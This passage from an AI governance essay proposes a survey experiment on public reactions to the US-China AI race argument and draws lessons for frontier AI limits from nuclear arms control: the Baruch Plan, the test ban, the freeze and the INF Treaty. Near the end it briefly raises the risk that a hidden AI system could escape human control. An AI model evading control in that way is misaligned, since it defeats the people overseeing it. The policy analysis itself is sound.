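No large published experiment seems to have tested the main replies to the race argument, but newer surveys provide some relevant evidence. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) draws on a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Taiwan, about military AI, trust in the major powers and confidence in the international order. These answers could help identify people who would be hard to reassure about a rival, but they don't show what would reassure them.

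In a better experiment, researchers would describe the same agreement to everyone, such as one in which the United States and China each cap the computing power used to train new models. They would then randomly assign each person to one of seven groups.

| Group | What people read after the description |
|---|---|
| 1 | A neutral text that mentions no rival's motives |
| 2 | The race argument: China will cheat, and the United States will lose its lead |
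| 3 | The race argument, then the reply that the winner might lose control of what it built |
| 4 | The race argument, then evidence that Chinese officials also worry about losing control |
| 5 | The race argument, then an account of what inspectors could and could not detect |
| 6 | The race argument, then a promise that the United States would hold back only while China did |
| 7 | The race argument, then the claim that the cap would preserve the American lead |

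The difference between the first two groups would show how much harm the race argument does. Comparing the second group with each of the others would show which reply undoes that harm. The first two groups would need neutral filler so that everyone read texts of the same length.

Researchers would need about 600 people with an opinion in each group, or 4,200 in all, to have a good chance of detecting an effect as small as the war-risk message's. They would need four times as many to detect an effect half that size, and many more still to compare Republicans with Democrats. They should also ask everyone again a month later, after showing half of them a new argument against the agreement.

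A conjoint experiment could fill the gap that Gallego and colleagues left, by varying whether China takes part in the agreement, how much inspectors can see, and what happens when they catch someone cheating. If people supported the agreement whenever China took part, even with weak inspections, verification would matter more for persuading governments than for persuading voters. If support collapsed without strong inspections, advocates would have to admit to the public that some of the verification tools are not ready.

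Zhang and Dafoe also proposed testing how people respond to accurate information about which country is ahead and by how much. People who learn that the United States is ahead might find a slowdown less alarming, or they might decide that the lead is worth protecting whatever the risks.

Researchers could also run a version in China, since two of the teams above have already surveyed people there about AI rules. They would have to use the Chinese race argument, in which the United States cheats or uses the agreement to keep China in second place.

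## When have rivals accepted limits on a technology they were competing over?

Rival governments have sometimes agreed to limit a technology they both wanted, and people who write about AI often look to nuclear weapons for examples. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that make this comparison. It finds that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, partly because it shows what would not work for AI.

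Cold War efforts to limit nuclear weapons had mixed results. The Baruch Plan of 1946 failed, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was a narrow success. The Nuclear Freeze campaign won the support of most Americans in the 1980s but did not achieve a freeze. The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of missiles.

### The Baruch Plan: one side had the bomb

In June 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented it at the United Nations, proposed that every country hand its dangerous nuclear work to an international authority, which would control the raw materials and run the dangerous plants itself. This arrangement would also make verification easier. Inspectors might struggle to tell a peaceful uranium plant from a military one, but if no country was allowed to own either kind, finding a nationally owned plant would prove that the country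 was cheating. Under the plan, no great power could veto the punishment for a violation.

Rivalry led to opposition to the plan in both Washington and Moscow. Some Americans did not want to share atomic knowledge with the Soviet Union. Advocates of international control replied that the American monopoly would not last, and the first Soviet test in 1949 proved them right. The Soviet Union objected that the United States would keep its bombs until the international authority was working, and wanted them destroyed first.

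Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Other researchers she reviews also blame growing Cold War tension, secrecy and domestic politics. The plan had effectively failed by the end of 1946, less than two years after Hiroshima.

### The test ban: leaving out what nobody could check

Demands to end nuclear tests grew after 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat with fallout. Opponents of a ban warned that the Soviet Union would test in secret. Their case became stronger in 1961, when the Soviet Union ended an informal three-year halt in testing with a series of enormous explosions.

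Advocates of a nuclear test ban first proposed inspections to verify compliance, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many. By early 1963 the United States wanted at least seven a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The inspections were mainly for telling underground tests from earthquakes, so the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could detect with its own instruments, without sending inspectors abroad.

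The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites Kennedy's estimate that the chance of the crisis leading to nuclear war was at least one in three. In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August. Kennedy reassured doubtful generals by promising to keep testing underground, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

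Graham's *The Politics of Failure* (1989), a study of American opinion and arms control, calls the treaty a "partial success". The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but the two superpowers then exploded more bombs underground than they had set off before it.

### The freeze: "mutual" and "verifiable" by design

In 1979 American peace groups were asking their own country to stop making and deploying nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. That December, Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, told them that most Americans would support a halt if both countries had to stop. Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that her speech started a new movement.

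Forsberg's "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", published in April 1980, asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with new missiles and aircraft to carry them. She argued that the arsenals were about equal and that a freeze would keep them so. Her proposal addressed the race argument because both countries would stop together, so neither would fall behind.

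The organisers planned to win over peace groups first, then large interest groups and the wider public, before entering electoral politics. They turned down offers of an East Coast office and chose St. Louis to show that the movement was national. The first ballots came sooner than they wanted, when enthusiasts in western Massachusetts put a nuclear freeze to the vote in November 1980. Maar notes in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that it passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that voted for Ronald Reagan on the same day.

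| Date | Who voted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | Towns in western Massachusetts | 59 of 62 for a freeze |
| March 1982 | Vermont town meetings | 159 of 180 for a freeze |
| Mid-1982 | House Foreign Affairs Committee | 26 to 9 for a freeze |
| 5 August 1982 | House of Representatives | 204 to 202 for a substitute that Reagan backed |
| Autumn 1982 | Ten states | Nine for a freeze |
| 4 May 1983 | House of Representatives | 278 to 149 for an amended freeze |
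| Later | Senate, with a Republican majority | Freeze defeated |

Nearly a million people joined a rally in New York in June 1982. The campaign group Nukewatch estimates that 18 million Americans voted on the nuclear freeze that autumn, about 60 per cent of them in favour. By November 1983, more than 370 city councils and one or both chambers of 23 state legislatures had endorsed it.

Congress was harder to win over. The White House contacted virtually every wavering member before the August 1982 vote and still defeated the freeze by only two votes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Despite House vote, nuclear freeze may prove potent come November*. The freeze's supporters won in May 1983, but their victory meant less than its margin suggests. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* described the resolution as non-binding and reported that Reagan's supporters had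 added a condition that would end any freeze unless weapons reductions followed within a specified time.

### How opponents used the rivalry

Reagan said a nuclear freeze would leave the country "desperately vulnerable to nuclear blackmail". The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) denied that there was a race at all, because the United States had deployed three new or improved strategic missiles since 1971 and the Soviet Union at least nineteen. It argued that a freeze would preserve the Soviet lead and leave Moscow no reason to bargain that lead away. It also called a freeze "highly difficult, if not impossible" to verify.

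Advocates replied that the two arsenals were roughly equal overall and that the alternative was more dangerous. The Texas Observer (1982) relayed the warning that each side's new weapons would push the other to build more, raising the risk of war. It accepted that each side would need a way to check the other for cheating, and said the right method depended on the weapon. Satellites could count missile silos, for example, but could not see warheads inside a factory.

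The resolutions in Congress left this unsettled. They called on the two governments to decide "when and how" to achieve a verifiable freeze, so negotiators would have to work out how to make it verifiable. That wording let people with different views of Soviet honesty support the same text. It also made the resolutions easier for opponents to attack, because nobody could point to an inspection plan.

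Reagan also attacked the campaigners. In November 1982 he told reporters that "foreign agents" had helped instigate the movement. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee answered that the FBI and CIA had no evidence of Soviet control. A poll that Time published soon afterwards found that only 32 per cent of Americans saw the freeze as a genuine grass-roots drive, down from 38 per cent in June. When the evangelist Billy Graham went to a disarmament conference in Moscow, other evangelicals said the Soviets had used him. Critics of Sanders's panel with Chinese scientists made much the same charge 44 years later.

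### What happened to support when the Soviets might gain?

Most Americans supported a nuclear freeze, but more than half of that support depended on the belief that it would not favour the Soviets. Five polls in 1983 found an average of 72 per cent in favour and 20 per cent against, almost the same as in 1982. The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* (1982) reported a New York Times/CBS poll in which 72 per cent supported a freeze at present levels, but only 30 per cent would support one that gave the Soviets an advantage.

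That question was about an advantage, and cheating is only one way to gain one. Heritage claimed that two decades of surveys showed that Americans opposed any agreement that relied on the Soviets to police themselves. Heritage was arguing against the freeze, but its claim fits the campaign's own wording. California's ballot text, for instance, called for a halt that both sides could verify.

The poll may also explain why the freeze did not become policy despite its popularity. Graham compared more than 500 surveys with government decisions on four earlier arms control efforts. He concluded that public support below 50 per cent rarely influences decisions, 60 per cent can overcome powerful officials, and 70 per cent makes the political system act. By those thresholds, the freeze should have succeeded with 72 per cent support and failed with 30 per cent. Opponents therefore gained more by disputing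 the balance of forces than by defending the arms race. In polls on AI, support for limits falls similarly when respondents hear that their country might fall behind.

### The INF Treaty and the dispute over Reagan

The INF Treaty covered land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In November 1981 Reagan offered to keep new American missiles out of Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own, a proposal that became known as the zero option. Maar cites the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who says most observers thought the offer was meant to produce a stalemate. The Soviet Union refused, and walked out of the talks when the American missiles arrived in late 1983.

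Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985, eventually accepted a version of Reagan's proposal. He stopped insisting that the United States limit its missile-defence programme in return, and agreed to destroy 1,846 missiles while the United States destroyed 846. He also let in inspectors to watch the missiles' destruction, and each country kept a permanent inspection post outside a missile plant in the other. American conservatives warned that the Soviets would cheat, and one group compared Reagan to Neville Chamberlain. Reagan answered with a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify". The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5.

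Historians disagree about how much credit the freeze campaign deserves. Wittner thinks public pressure changed Reagan's mind about arms control. He points out that Reagan had opposed every earlier nuclear arms control agreement, and that in April 1982, soon after the freeze resolution reached Congress, Reagan began to say that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983, Reagan told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev said he had absorbed demands from the peace movement into his own thinking.

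Others, including Paul Lettow and Martin and Annelise Anderson, portray Reagan as having wanted to abolish nuclear weapons all along. Maar objects that this neglects domestic politics, and uses White House memos to show how worried officials were about the freeze. One from April 1982 said it might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge".

The memos show that the White House took the campaign seriously, but they weaken one part of Wittner's case. In one, an aide recommended adopting the freeze's language to "win the propaganda battle". If softer words were a tactic, they are poor evidence of a change of policy. Reagan's private remark in 1983 is better evidence, because he tied his idea to the political pressure. The remark also fits Lettow's view, since pressure may have encouraged Reagan to act on a wish he already had.

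The timing limits how much credit the campaign can take for the treaty. Reagan made his offer before the freeze reached Congress, and *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement* finds that until the end of 1981 the White House worried more about protests in Europe. The freeze had lost much of its momentum by the time Gorbachev came to power. Maar attributes the decline partly to politicians who used the idea to win votes and then weakened it, and partly to Reagan's plan for a missile shield, which let him promise safety without a freeze. A supporter of bargaining from strength could add that Moscow had little reason to trade away its missiles until the American ones arrived. The campaign probably made arms control more attractive to Reagan, but the treaty also needed a Soviet leader who wanted it.

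### Does a first step help?

Kennedy's announcement in June 1963 was a conciliatory first step, and the Soviet Union answered it within weeks. Gorbachev took a similar step in 1985 by halting Soviet nuclear tests. The United States did not join him, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1987.

Survey experiments on the US-China trade war suggest how the public in each country might react to such moves. Researchers questioned people in both countries and randomly varied which government cut its tariffs first and whether the other replied with no cut, a smaller cut, an equal cut or a larger one.

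When the other country made a cut first, 67 to 72 per cent of Americans approved of their own government responding with a cut, depending on its size, and 77 to 84 per cent of Chinese respondents approved of theirs doing so. Americans preferred an equal cut to a smaller or larger one. They approved less when their government ignored a Chinese cut than when China ignored an American one, even though ignoring the Chinese cut left the United States $100 billion better off in the scenario.

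Approval fell sharply in both countries when people's own country had moved first and the other replied with a smaller cut. A government that takes a first step on AI should therefore choose one that its rival can match and that both publics can recognise as equal. If each country declared one large training run, the exchange would meet that test better than an American slowdown in return for a Chinese statement about safety.

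Tariffs are easier to cooperate on than frontier AI, though. Consumers in both countries gain from lower tariffs, customs officers can see whether the other side has cut them, and a government can restore its own tariffs in a day. A government that slows its AI developers may be unable to recover the lost time. The experiments also measured approval of hypothetical decisions and did not include a rival accused of cheating.

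### Which conditions separate the treaties from the failures?

| Condition | Baruch Plan | Test ban | Freeze | INF Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frightening event | Yes: Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Yes: fallout and the Cuban crisis | Partly: an arms build-up and talk of winnable war | Partly: the missile stand-off in Europe |
| Rough parity | No: one side had the bomb | No, but each could badly damage the other | Yes overall, though Reagan denied it | Yes overall, though the Soviets had more of these missiles |
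| Workable checks | No | Yes, from a distance | For some weapons only | Yes, with inspectors |
| Elite converts | Some in Washington, not in Moscow | Both leaders | Senators and bishops, not the president | Both leaders |
| Main prize left untouched | No | Yes: underground tests continued | No | Yes: long-range missiles remained |
| Outcome | No agreement | Treaty | No freeze | Treaty |

Both treaties had workable checks, support from both leaders, and a limit that left each country with the weapons it valued most. Fear does not distinguish them from the failures, since the most frightening event came before the failed Baruch Plan. Exact parity does not either, because the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1963.

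Four cases cannot show which of those three conditions mattered, because all three appeared together. Anyone filling in the table also knows how each case ended, which may bias their judgment of the doubtful entries. The cases are also famous, and less famous ones might not fit the pattern. For example, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, yet the superpowers signed it. The Soviet Union then built a huge secret biological weapons programme. So governments can agree to limits without workable checks, but the agreement may not restrain them.

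### How is frontier AI different?

Governments owned the nuclear weapons they agreed to limit, whereas private companies develop frontier AI and sell it to millions of customers, so a limit on AI has more opponents at home. Supporters of the nuclear freeze could also promise that it would save money, and New Jersey's ballot text proposed spending the savings on "human needs and tax reduction". A limit on AI would cost companies revenue and might delay useful products. Finke expects developers to put great effort into satisfying any condition for loosening a limit, whether or not the danger has passed.

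Other countries can also detect the explosion from a bomb test, whereas a training run produces no such signal, and the available checks work much better on large data centres than on small ones. Banning only the nuclear tests that outsiders could detect worked because both governments could tolerate underground tests. A similar limit on AI would fail to cover the main danger if a hidden system could escape human control.

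A nuclear test was the same kind of event in 1987 as in 1963, but a fixed compute threshold allows more capable models as training methods improve. Negotiators would have to keep revising the threshold, and each revision would reopen the argument over who gains.

Unlike nuclear treaties, AI limits also need a planned ending, because most proposed bans and pauses are temporary. Finke examined the termination rules in security and environmental agreements, including the treaties on nuclear proliferation and biological weapons, and found that none specified when its purpose would be fulfilled. The rules mostly cover countries that want to leave early. He suggests a fixed term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming development.

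He would let a country withdraw with four months' notice, because the fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build and members would need time to stay ahead of an outsider. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months' notice. A longer notice period gives members more time to respond to a departure but makes joining more frightening.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes that loss of control is a danger that earlier arms races lacked, and this difference could make AI easier to limit. A government that distrusted its rival could still fear its own AI, as it could fear fallout from its own nuclear tests. But fallout showed up in milk and children's teeth, and its cause was clear, while many leaders still dispute that AI could escape control. Finke argues that governments accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they strongly believed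 in the danger, and President Trump shows no such belief about AI.

### Which lessons survive?

A proposal that preserves the leader's advantage will look like domination to the country behind, regardless of how the weapon works. Amodei's plan shares this weakness with the Baruch Plan. Boudreaux and colleagues apply the lesson directly to AI, and also observe that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. But waiting for parity is also dangerous. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, so a treaty may be easiest to sign when the race is riskiest.

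The two treaties are good precedents for narrow red lines, such as human control of nuclear weapons or a ban on AI-designed pathogens, but poor precedents for a pause. The freeze was the closest to a pause, and it failed despite enormous public support. A narrow agreement can also reduce the pressure for a broader one. After 1963, people had less reason to worry about fallout, but the arms race continued with underground tests.

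The freeze campaign shows that a mutual and verifiable limit can attract millions of people who would reject their own country stopping alone. Reagan argued against the freeze by telling Americans that the Soviet Union was ahead. A campaign for a mutual limit on AI would be open to the same attack, because many Americans already believe that China is ahead in AI.

Agreements also have to be maintained. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a missile the treaty banned. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) treats nuclear policy as a satisfactory template for AI, but notes that New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

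Scher and colleagues warn that a precedent shows that governments can carry out a measure, not that it will work for AI. There is still a case for drafting agreements before any government wants them, since six years passed before a Soviet leader was ready to accept the zero option.
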